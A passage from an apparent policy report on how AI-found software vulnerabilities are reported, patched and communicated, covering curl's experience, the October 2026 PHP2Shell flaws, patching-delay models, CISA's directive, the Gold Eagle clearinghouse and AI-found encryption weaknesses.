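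Evidence on the quality of the reports is mixed. Professional testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another major cryptography library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. He said a working exploit helps most because an engineer can verify the flaw straight away.

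Only five of curl's 45 findings were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a much lower share than in the testers' sample, but the two samples are hardly comparable. The testers examined only findings rated severe, from many projects, while nearly all of curl's were minor and came from code that people and AI tools search every day. Unreviewed reports may well be worth having for a project that still has severe flaws to find, but a heavily audited project will probably spend most of its effort on trivial reports. Anthropic could reduce this work by removing duplicates and sending only severe findings by default.

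KIberblick argues for more checking before anyone sends a report. It has used AI scanning to report 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a reproducible proof, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. For flaws Anthropic reported, the figure is 12%, although both sent about seven or eight reports per project. KIberblick is promoting its own work, and its small sample may include unusually responsive maintainers. Separate patch rates for Anthropic's reviewed and unreviewed reports would be a better test of whether checking helps, but Anthropic's published totals combine the two.

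### Patches written by AI

If a model can find a flaw, it can usually also propose a repair. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a product companies can use to scan their own code, produces a patch for each validated finding. A person has to approve the patch before it takes effect, and SecurityWeek reports that this is also true of the version that runs on Mythos 5.

Companies used this product with Claude Opus 4.7 to make 2,100 patches in three weeks, or about 100 a day, some 30 times the open-source rate. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who owns the code. A company can change its own software as soon as an employee approves, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a coordinated release. The comparison suggests that writing the patch is often not the slow part. But Anthropic does not say how many companies were involved or how many of the patches later needed correcting,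 so the figure is evidence only of speed.

A correct patch must stop the demonstrated attack without breaking anything users rely on, and it should also deal with the same mistake elsewhere in the code. A model can run the original attack again to check that it now fails, and the project's existing tests can partly check that nothing else broke. Dealing with the same mistake elsewhere is harder, and failing to do so can be harmful because attackers can use AI to look for similar mistakes once a fix is announced. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and omissions.

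curl provides the most direct evidence on correctness, because its maintainers examined the suggested patches independently. Some were almost exactly what the code needed. More commonly, Stenberg writes, a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The backwards report is a warning against automatic approval, since a maintainer who trusted it would have made curl less safe. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the 41 real problems still had no fix, even with a model's suggestions available for several of the findings.

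One project's experience suggests that, for now, AI-written patches shorten the repair step, but someone still has to understand the code. Because this was a single project with mostly trivial flaws, it cannot establish how often such patches are right. They should help most where a flaw is simple and the project has thorough tests. In a cryptography library such as wolfSSL, a subtle error can undo the protection without any visible fault, so a maintainer would be wise to check every line of such a patch.

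### Money and people for maintainers

Much of the available help pays for the use of AI. Anthropic's $35 million fund consists of credits for Claude, which don't pay for the hours that maintainers spend reading reports and reviewing patches. TNW (2026) reports that grants will go towards patching current flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of flaw. Such designs could reduce the number of future reports, which faster scanning and patching don't do.

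Anthropic's support for Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, addresses the problem more directly, since it is meant to help maintainers process and triage reports. OpenAI launched a comparable effort, Patch the Planet, in June as part of Daybreak (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*).

With so many programmes, several could report the same flaw to the same volunteer. Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the US government announced on 14 July, could reduce this duplication. Aspen Digital wants it to coordinate with existing efforts, most of which don't include the government or give maintainers a say in how they run. Aspen Digital also finds too little public detail to judge how Gold Eagle would check and prioritise patches.

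Maintainers may gain more when the people who find flaws also help fix them. The start-up AISLE spent about a year examining curl with its own AI tools and found 35 vulnerabilities that received CVEs. Its employees also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) has only praise for the arrangement, including the accuracy of the findings and the skill of the people behind them. Stenberg was far less enthusiastic about the 45 reports that arrived by email. However, AISLE's approach needs several engineers who know the project well, which would be hard to arrange for all 680 projects to which Anthropic has already sent reports.

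## From a finished fix to protected systems

Attackers can learn roughly where a flaw was from a published patch. Every organisation that runs the software therefore has to install the patch before someone works out how to attack the unpatched version.

### What a patch gives away

A developer repairs a flaw by changing some lines of code. Anyone can compare the new version with the old one and see what changed, even if the developer announces few details. An attacker can then study one small part of the program instead of searching all of it. Falcon Internet (2026), a web hosting company, calls a published patch "effectively a map to the vulnerability". Companies that sell closed software can make the comparison harder, but they still have to send customers the corrected program.

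Someone then has to turn this knowledge into a working attack, which used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Language models are getting good at this task, as Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench showed. CISA (2026) says only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and its exploitation, while Silvanovich would plan as if there were no gap. Both are judgements about where things are heading rather than measurements.

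Maintainers can reduce the danger by giving a finished patch privately to the biggest users before publishing it. The maintainers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, tried this in autumn 2026.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, had been in PHP for more than a decade. Under the right conditions, they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

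Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, writes that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not exploit them. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the foundation, by its own, more critical account, found one of the two flaws that year and then stalled for months. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) attributes the delay to decision-making by consensus and a shortage of specialists.

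In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the flaws through Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cyber models. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, reports that OpenAI and the security company Wiz were among those who verified the flaws, but Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, credits Wiz with the discovery. Calif also built working exploits, so the maintainers could no longer treat the flaws as harmless. In this case, restricted access to a model clearly led to the repair of a serious flaw.

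The maintainers then had between 51 and 81 days, depending on when in August the work began, to prepare a fix and get it to the largest hosting companies. The flaws' identifiers leaked shortly before the planned release, so the project brought it forward by a day, to 21 October. The developer Daniel Scherzer published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

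| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| August | Calif finds the flaws | 51 to 81 before |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack | 4 before |
| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | Amazon sees the earliest of several demonstration exploits | 12 hours before |
| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches | 0 |
| 23 October | Details of another serious PHP flaw become public | 2 after |
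| 24 October | An attack succeeds on a researcher's decoy server | 3 after |
| 25 October | Researchers find traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers | 4 after |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws | 29 after |

Many site owners heard about the flaws before they could get a patch. Some people suggested temporary settings that might reduce the risk, but a PHP developer warned that only an update would remove it. Owners who did not want to take that risk had to take their sites offline. British officials took down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution, and other European governments also disconnected servers.

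Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, shipped the fixes before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports are unconvincing and that the decision was wrong. Amazon's records partly support Lorenc, because they show attempted attacks from before the release, though Amazon could not tell whether any would have worked on a real system. Shipping early protected Chainguard's customers a few hours sooner, but it also gave attackers a patch to study while everyone else waited.

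Reports of the attacks seem to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes "mass activity" soon after the release, while SC Media UK's headline is *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The likely explanation is that attackers probed many servers but got into few. Wiz saw a limited number of attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked against any target, although some of its partners privately had exploits that worked against several. The attack needs a server to handle requests in a particular order, which is easy to arrange on a test machine but hard on a busy website.

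By late October nobody had reported a mass attack, but attackers had already taken control of some servers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the dated reports, including one from the security company Dream. Dream found traces of what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had combined the PHP2Shell flaw with a second one to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. Dream's report appeared only in November, so two weeks without reported attacks after a patch is weak evidence that nobody has used the flaw.

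Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The limited damage does not show whether it did. Attackers could not break into sites that were offline or already patched, but the difficulty of the attack would have protected many others anyway, and nobody can separate these effects after the event. Whittaker credits the secrecy but also thinks defenders were lucky, because an easier flaw would have left much less room for mistakes.

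The largest hosts had the patch before publication. The web host DreamHost had updated its entire network by about the following day. Most other operators had a day or so of warning between the leak and the patch. That was enough time to call in staff, warn customers and decide whether to disconnect, but they could not repair anything until the patch arrived.

Installing updates promptly did not fully protect systems. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the seven flaws fixed in November existed because an October fix was incomplete. The flaw that became public on 23 October was not patched until the same November updates, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). For nearly four weeks, attackers could read about that flaw while defenders had no official patch.

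### How soon attackers strike and how soon users update

Researchers measure the time to exploitation in several ways, and in the PHP case two of these measures differ by a week. The first known attempt came four days before the patch, and the first confirmed success came three days after it. Defenders therefore had three days to apply the patch if only confirmed successes count, but were already late on the day of its release if attempts count too.

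Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes the average number of days between a flaw's patch and its first exploitation. The average covers flaws that attackers are known to have used, except those used before a patch existed. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 in 2021 and 2022, and to five for flaws disclosed in 2023. The 2023 figure is based on a few dozen flaws. All of these figures predate models like Mythos Preview, so AI cannot explain most of the decline. The series also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever attacks, so the five-day average is a better guide to the time available to fix a dangerous flaw than an ordinary one.

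Installation is much slower. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used. Less urgent patches probably take longer to install.

The type of equipment makes a large difference:

- **Office computers** are the easiest to update, because an organisation can send the same patch to thousands of laptops and restart them overnight. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) says that most instances of high-risk flaws are on ordinary user devices that suit automatic patching. Qualys sells patching tools, but the claim is plausible. It also means that an organisation can fix most of its flaws by number while its most important servers stay exposed.
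- **Internet-facing devices**, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, are the ones attackers can reach directly. Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the listed flaws in such devices over a year, and took a median of 32 days when they did.
- **Industrial control equipment**, which runs pumps, turbines and production lines, is poorly covered by these figures. Security teams often avoid scanning it because a scan can disrupt older controllers, so even the owner may not know which versions are running.

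### Why hospitals and utilities are slow

A hospital that restarts its record system to install a patch has to switch its wards to paper for an hour or more, so it tests the patch first and schedules the restart for a quiet night. A power station or water plant may run its controllers continuously for months. Its engineers wait to patch them until a planned shutdown, which may come only once or twice a year.

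Safety rules add another wait. The maker of an infusion pump or a scanner has to check that a patch doesn't change how the device treats patients, and a hospital that installs the patch without the maker's approval may lose technical support or cause a malfunction. In a chemical plant, a change to the system that shuts down a reactor can require fresh safety tests. These checks are justified because a bad patch on a ventilator, unlike one on an office laptop, can kill someone.

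Some equipment never gets a patch. A hospital scanner can stay in use for many years after the maker of its operating system stops issuing fixes. Many web servers have the same problem, because the October patches covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5 and these servers run older ones. Their owners have to upgrade PHP before they can install the fix, and upgrading may break the website.

Small operators are also short of staff. A rural water utility may have one technician who looks after the computers along with other duties. If three urgent patches arrive in the same week, the technician has to put off two of them.

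Advance warning helps with some of these delays. If a hospital knows that an important patch will arrive on a certain date, it can reserve a maintenance night and have staff ready, without learning anything about the flaw. A utility might move a planned shutdown by a few weeks to install the patch. But warning doesn't shorten the wait for a manufacturer's safety tests unless the manufacturer also receives the patch early, and it doesn't help with devices that their makers no longer support.

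### A half-life for unpatched systems

A simple model turns these delays into a number of exposed systems. Suppose organisations fix half of the remaining unpatched systems every h days. The share still exposed t days after the patch is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 30 days, half of the systems are still exposed after a month and an eighth after three months. The table compares this with the two Verizon measurements. The last row adds a group of systems that are never fixed, based on the 46% of flaws in internet-facing devices that organisations failed to fix fully within a year.

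| Assumption | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 30 days | 72% | 50% | 12.5% |
| h = 55 days | 84% | 69% | 32% |
| h = 32 days, with 46% never fixed | 86% | 74% | 54% |

In the invented example of a browser and a hospital, the hospital took 45 days to install a patch, which would be slightly better than average by Verizon's 2024 measure.

Real patching doesn't follow the curve closely. With a half-life of 55 days, the curve predicts that 69% of flaws are still open after 30 days and 1% after a year, but Verizon found about 85% and 8%. Organisations start more slowly than the curve predicts because they spend the first weeks testing and scheduling, when an attacker with a fresh exploit has the most targets. They also leave more systems unpatched after a year.

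The systems left at the end need a separate term. If a share u is never patched, the formula becomes

S(t) = u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h)

With h at 30 days and u at 10%, 21% of systems are exposed after 90 days instead of 12.5%. After a year, 10% are still exposed, and waiting longer does not reduce that share. Someone has to replace those systems, disconnect them or put another defence in front of them. That work does not depend on any particular flaw, so it can start well before a new model appears.

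The model also gives every system equal weight, although one hosting company may run a million websites and one water plant may serve a city. Attackers can scan the internet for servers that still run the old version rather than choosing targets at random. If a million servers were vulnerable at the start, an exposed share of 12.5% therefore gives them 125,000 targets.

Private early patching, as with PHP, improves the starting position. If the big hosts have already fixed a share e of all systems by the time the patch is public, everyone else starts from a smaller total, and the gain is equivalent to

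h × log₂(1 / (1 − e)) days

of ordinary patching. Fixing half of the systems in advance is worth one half-life, or 30 days in the simplest case, and fixing three quarters is worth 60. No one has published the real share for PHP. The formula does suggest why maintainers should share a patch with a few very large hosts and stop there. Those hosts account for most of the possible gain, while every further recipient is another possible source of a leak. A small site that patches itself gets no benefit from the arrangement until the public release.

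### What CISA can order

CISA can, at least formally, require federal civilian agencies to patch. Since 2021 it has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and given agencies a deadline for fixing each one. On 10 June 2026 it replaced the old rules with a new binding operational directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026). The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies.

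The deadline for each flaw depends on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack from finding a target to breaking in, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations in one table.

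| Flaw and system | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not reachable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in catalogue, reachable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not reachable | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
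| In catalogue, reachable | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Some of these deadlines are very short. Fixing 90% of systems within three days would require a half-life of about 0.9 days, roughly one-sixtieth of the one Verizon measured. To free up time for this, CISA lets agencies postpone less urgent work, sometimes until the next major upgrade.

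The directive also requires agencies to fix some flaws before anyone has exploited them. Even if a flaw is not in the catalogue, agencies must fix it within three days if outsiders can reach the system, automate the attack and gain total control. This makes sense when AI is shortening the time between patch and attack, because an agency that waited for evidence of exploitation would often be too late. As AI agents become able to carry out more of an attack on their own, more flaws should count as automatable. An unexploited flaw that gives total control of a reachable server would then have to be fixed in three days instead of 14, and agencies would have more urgent patches to install with the same staff.

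Agencies need the answers to all four questions before they know their deadline. CISA says it publishes three of the answers for every CVE, leaving agencies to work out which systems are reachable. But Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had the necessary ratings when the directive came out. For the rest, agencies have to judge for themselves how easily an attack could be automated and how much control it would give the attacker. Garrity's company sells the missing ratings, so it benefits from pointing out the gap. The gap would matter most during a surge of new flaws, when CISA has the least time to rate them.

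The deadlines become mandatory on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive's release, so no compliance figures exist yet. Experience with earlier directives is discouraging. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the previous rules on known exploited flaws made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline. In September the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined a different directive, which required safer settings for cloud software by June 2025. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the settings in place, and 78 were still not compliant in February 2026. At that rate, the number of non-compliant agencies would halve about every four years.

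That comparison is a little unfair, because an agency missing a single setting counted as non-compliant, and changing a setting across a whole department can disrupt more work than installing a patch. But the inspector general's explanation, that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply fully and on time, applies to both.

CISA can still set a deadline in an emergency. On 27 October, six days after the PHP patches came out, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until the 29th to address the flaws. An agency that used all of that time would have been exposed for eight days after the patches came out, including five days after the first confirmed break-in on a decoy server.

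CISA has less influence over everyone else. The directive applies to contractors only through their contracts, which agencies have to review, according to the law firm Wiley in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Companies that sell cloud services to the government have a firmer obligation, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services, is making matching rules mandatory on the same date, 7 December. This may also protect some private customers, if their cloud company patches the same systems for them as for the government.

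The deadlines don't bind hospitals, banks or utilities. CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local bodies and infrastructure operators to adopt the directive's measures, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals. WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, passed the directive on to its members. Its *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* cites Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as reasons to expect even less time between disclosure and attack. A utility with one technician can use the table to decide which patches to install first, but it gets no extra staff to install the rest.

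## Warning and briefing the operators of critical infrastructure

A water utility with one technician can do a lot to protect itself before a patch arrives, or if none ever does. For instance, the technician can take a pump controller off the internet without knowing which flaw an attacker would use. Agencies can therefore give operators useful warnings without revealing the details of a model or a flaw, as long as the warnings say what to do and arrive in time.

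### Measures that need no patch

The times below are rough estimates for an operator with some technical staff.

| Time needed | Measure | What it achieves | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Disconnect equipment that does not need the internet | Attackers can no longer reach it directly | Nobody has a full list of what is connected |
| Hours to days | Require a second login step for remote access | A stolen password is no longer enough | Older equipment may not support it |
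| Hours to days | Watch the logs and put response staff on call | Staff notice an intruder sooner | A small operator has nobody at night |
| Weeks | Separate the office network from the control network | An infected laptop cannot reach the pumps | Forgotten connections, planned downtime |
| Weeks | Restore systems from backups as a test | An attack causes a shorter outage | Spare machines, staff time |
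| Weeks | Rehearse an attack | Managers know who may order a shutdown | Getting the right people together |
| Months or years | Replace equipment that its maker no longer supports | Permanent weaknesses disappear | Money, delivery times, planned shutdowns |

These measures work against unknown flaws because they add steps to an attack. The simulated company network on which Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview took 32 steps to capture. Suppose an attacker has a 97% chance of completing each step. The chance of completing them all is

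0.97³² ≈ 38%

If the company separates its networks and adds a second login step, and the attacker gets past each of these barriers half the time, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 9%. But an automated attacker can easily try again, and in ten independent attempts it would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Someone therefore also has to watch the logs and shut the attacker out after the first failures.

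Most of this advice is old. On 3 September 2026 the NSA was still promoting basic "cyber hygiene" as effective against AI-enhanced targeting, according to its *Press Releases & Statements*.

Operators cannot wait for a warning about a particular model before starting the slow measures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. A utility may be able to replace its oldest controllers within two years if it orders them now, but a 30-day warning would barely leave time to complete the paperwork.

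### A design for early warning

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to Congress sets out three roles. Finders, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, discover dangerous capabilities in a model. A coordinator collects their reports, judges how urgent they are and passes them to defenders, mainly government agencies and AI companies, who act on them.

In the proposal's example, a company learns during development that its model can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems. The company reports this to the coordinator, who alerts CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain kinds of flaws in old systems still in use. CISA then arranges a priority contract under which the developer and infrastructure companies regularly scan those systems so their owners can patch them.

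The coordinator would sit in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It would start with $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Developers would have to report if training a model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For each type of danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, one agency would lead a working group of officials, companies and civil society. The most severe threats would go to the president.

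A developer may keep quiet for fear that a report will expose trade secrets or lead regulators to act against it. The proposal would therefore exempt some reports from freedom of information requests, protect whistleblowers and limit certain kinds of liability.

The proposal relied on reporting rules in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Reporting under the current order is voluntary. Even so, in April 2026 the first steps went much as proposed, when Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do and briefed CISA. Verification stalled because CISA waited about nine weeks for the model.

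The proposal focuses on agencies and large companies and mostly does not specify how information would get from a working group to a rural utility. In practice, that last step depends on trade associations and sector groups such as WaterISAC. For example, after the Five Eyes governments warned about AI and cyber risk on 22 June, IHA, an Illinois hospital association, passed the warning to its members in *Agencies issue joint statement on AI and increased cyber risk*.

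### Where a warning slows down

If a warning starts out classified, officials may be able to share it only with people who hold security clearances. The NCSC learned of an AI-found weakness in encryption from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the affected algorithms even after the Americans had issued a public warning. Officials can save time by writing an unclassified list of actions alongside the classified report. Someone still has to approve that list, ideally before the first agency sends the report.

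Companies also hesitate to share information that could be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share threat information. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (September 2026), the law firm Wiley noted wide support for renewing it but advised companies to look for other protection, such as contract terms, in case it lapsed. A company that has to consult its lawyers before sharing information will probably report days or weeks later.

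CISA then has to turn reports into advice with its reduced staff. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported that the head of vulnerability response, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was about to leave. One departure is little evidence about a whole agency, but experience and contacts matter in this work. Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, describes an internal memo from November in which the acting director told senior leaders to consider a new set of priorities in every decision. Clear priorities may help a smaller agency, but it still needs people to phone utilities.

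The last delay is at the utility, where a lone technician cannot act on a general call for resilience. The technician needs to know which equipment the warning concerns, what to change, by when, and whom to call if the change stops the pumps. If nobody at the utility can make the change, it is more useful to warn the contractor who maintains its equipment, and one message to that contractor may protect dozens of utilities.

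### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director and in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to find and validate software flaws, keep different groups from scanning the same software, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

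The administration announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, though it was already operating. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. Open-source software providers and infrastructure companies take part. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to join them and noted that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix vulnerabilities.

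A report enters through CISA, where software helps staff check it and look for duplicates. Gold Eagle then notifies the maker of the affected software through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing disclosure platform. Wiley stresses that ordinary flaw reports still go straight to VINCE, and that a company under attack should use the usual incident channels. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, dates the launch of the main tool to August, about a month after the announcement.

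Under the early warning proposal, the Federation's coordinator would receive reports about capabilities, such as a model's ability to break into old control systems. Gold Eagle instead receives reports about individual flaws, usually in software that a utility cannot repair, so it gives the utility less time to prepare.

Small operators had trouble finding out how to take part. On 29 July there was still no guidance on how to join, how the government would protect confidential reports or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA had published some guidance by early September.

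The White House (2026) wrote in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. There are no public figures for how many flaws it has validated or how many patches it has helped to distribute. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch or protect first. That would be valuable, because it is more useful for an operator to know which three of 500 flaws affect its pumps than to receive the whole list. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August.

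### The warning to bank chiefs

In April 2026 US officials warned the heads of banks about Mythos Preview. Telling chief executives makes sense because they can approve overtime, spending and hours of downtime that a security manager cannot. Banks are among the easiest operators to warn, because their regulators already know whom to call and at least the larger banks have security teams that can act the same day.

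A bank's options depended on whether it had access to the model. JPMorganChase, a Project Glasswing launch partner, could use it to search its own code for vulnerabilities. A bank outside the programme could take the general measures in the table, press its software suppliers for fixes and prepare to install them faster. Banks seldom publicise changes to their defences, so outsiders cannot tell how much the warning added to what banks would have done after Anthropic's announcement alone.

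Regulators can turn a warning into more specific tasks. Wiley reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has advised the companies it supervises to review whether they need to find and repair flaws faster. The Treasury's role in Gold Eagle also makes it natural for banks to take part in the clearinghouse. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that federal banking regulators may eventually refer to the initiative in their expectations for banks. Small banks would then have a reason to act even if a briefing alone had not prompted them to. Water utilities are a harder case because there are tens of thousands of them, too many to brief all their managers in one meeting.

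### The lattice results of November

Two sets of AI findings about encryption became public within a week of each other, and officials handled them very differently. The first concerned post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

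Anthropic's model found a new quantum attack on some of the problems that lattice cryptography relies on. The company gave its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The cryptographers' panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Because the panel had two weeks to review the results, operators had a clear answer on the day the attack became public.

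The lattices in question have k components, each of size n. Leaving out less important factors, the number of steps in the attack grows as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. As n increases, this grows much more slowly than the exponential growth that cryptographers would like an attacker to face. But NIST's standards keep n at 256 and raise security by increasing k, which appears in the exponent. CIRG estimates that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break, a number with over 300 digits. Known attacks are much cheaper and still far out of reach.

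CIRG expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to continue moving to the NIST standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It suggests choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. An operator could follow this advice without understanding lattices. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

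### The unpublished findings of December

The second set of findings affects encryption that people use now. The public learned of it in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | US government | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses |
| Before 3 December | NCSC | The discovery, through classified channels |
| 2 December | Everyone | AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption in use, with no immediate, widespread threat |
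| 3 December | Everyone | The weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice results |
| 5 December | Everyone | Anthropic and OpenAI had found them while testing unreleased models |

On 2 December the NSA also told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call that day. A cryptography researcher called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

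In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the government knew about the weaknesses before it warned other operators, or whether it could have warned them sooner. Some companies received more information than the public did. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, was briefed, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince.

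### How long replacing encryption takes

An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old encryption methods, including inside products it bought. It then has to update or replace those products, test them and get whoever runs the system at the other end of each connection to do the same. A bank cannot switch off an old method while card terminals and partner banks still depend on it. Some devices have encryption built into the hardware, so their owners must buy new ones.

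Another executive order that Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish upgrading. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the most important systems have earlier deadlines of 2030 for methods of agreeing on secret keys and 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Agencies therefore have about nine years for the whole job and four or five for the urgent part. American and British authorities want to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

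Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027, at most seven months after their statement. They had previously expected it to take several years. The new schedule suggests how fast the work can go, but both companies have plenty of engineers and write much of their own software, while a hospital would have to wait for its suppliers.

Delay has an extra cost for secrets, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A simple test, usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, shows who should worry. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption and z the years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

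x + y > z

Suppose patient records must stay secret for 20 years, a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption ten years from now. Anyone who copies a record today will then be able to read it ten years too early, and no later upgrade will prevent that. But if the hospital finishes in one year instead of four, it protects three more years of new records. An attacker can forge a digital signature only after breaking the signature method, which may be why the deadline for replacing signatures is a year later.

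In the meantime, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, for systems that cannot yet change. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) says that cryptography now develops faster than people are used to and that organisations must keep pace. Operators can make the next replacement quicker by using agile systems, in which engineers can swap one method for another without rebuilding everything around it.

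### Fatigue and tipping off attackers

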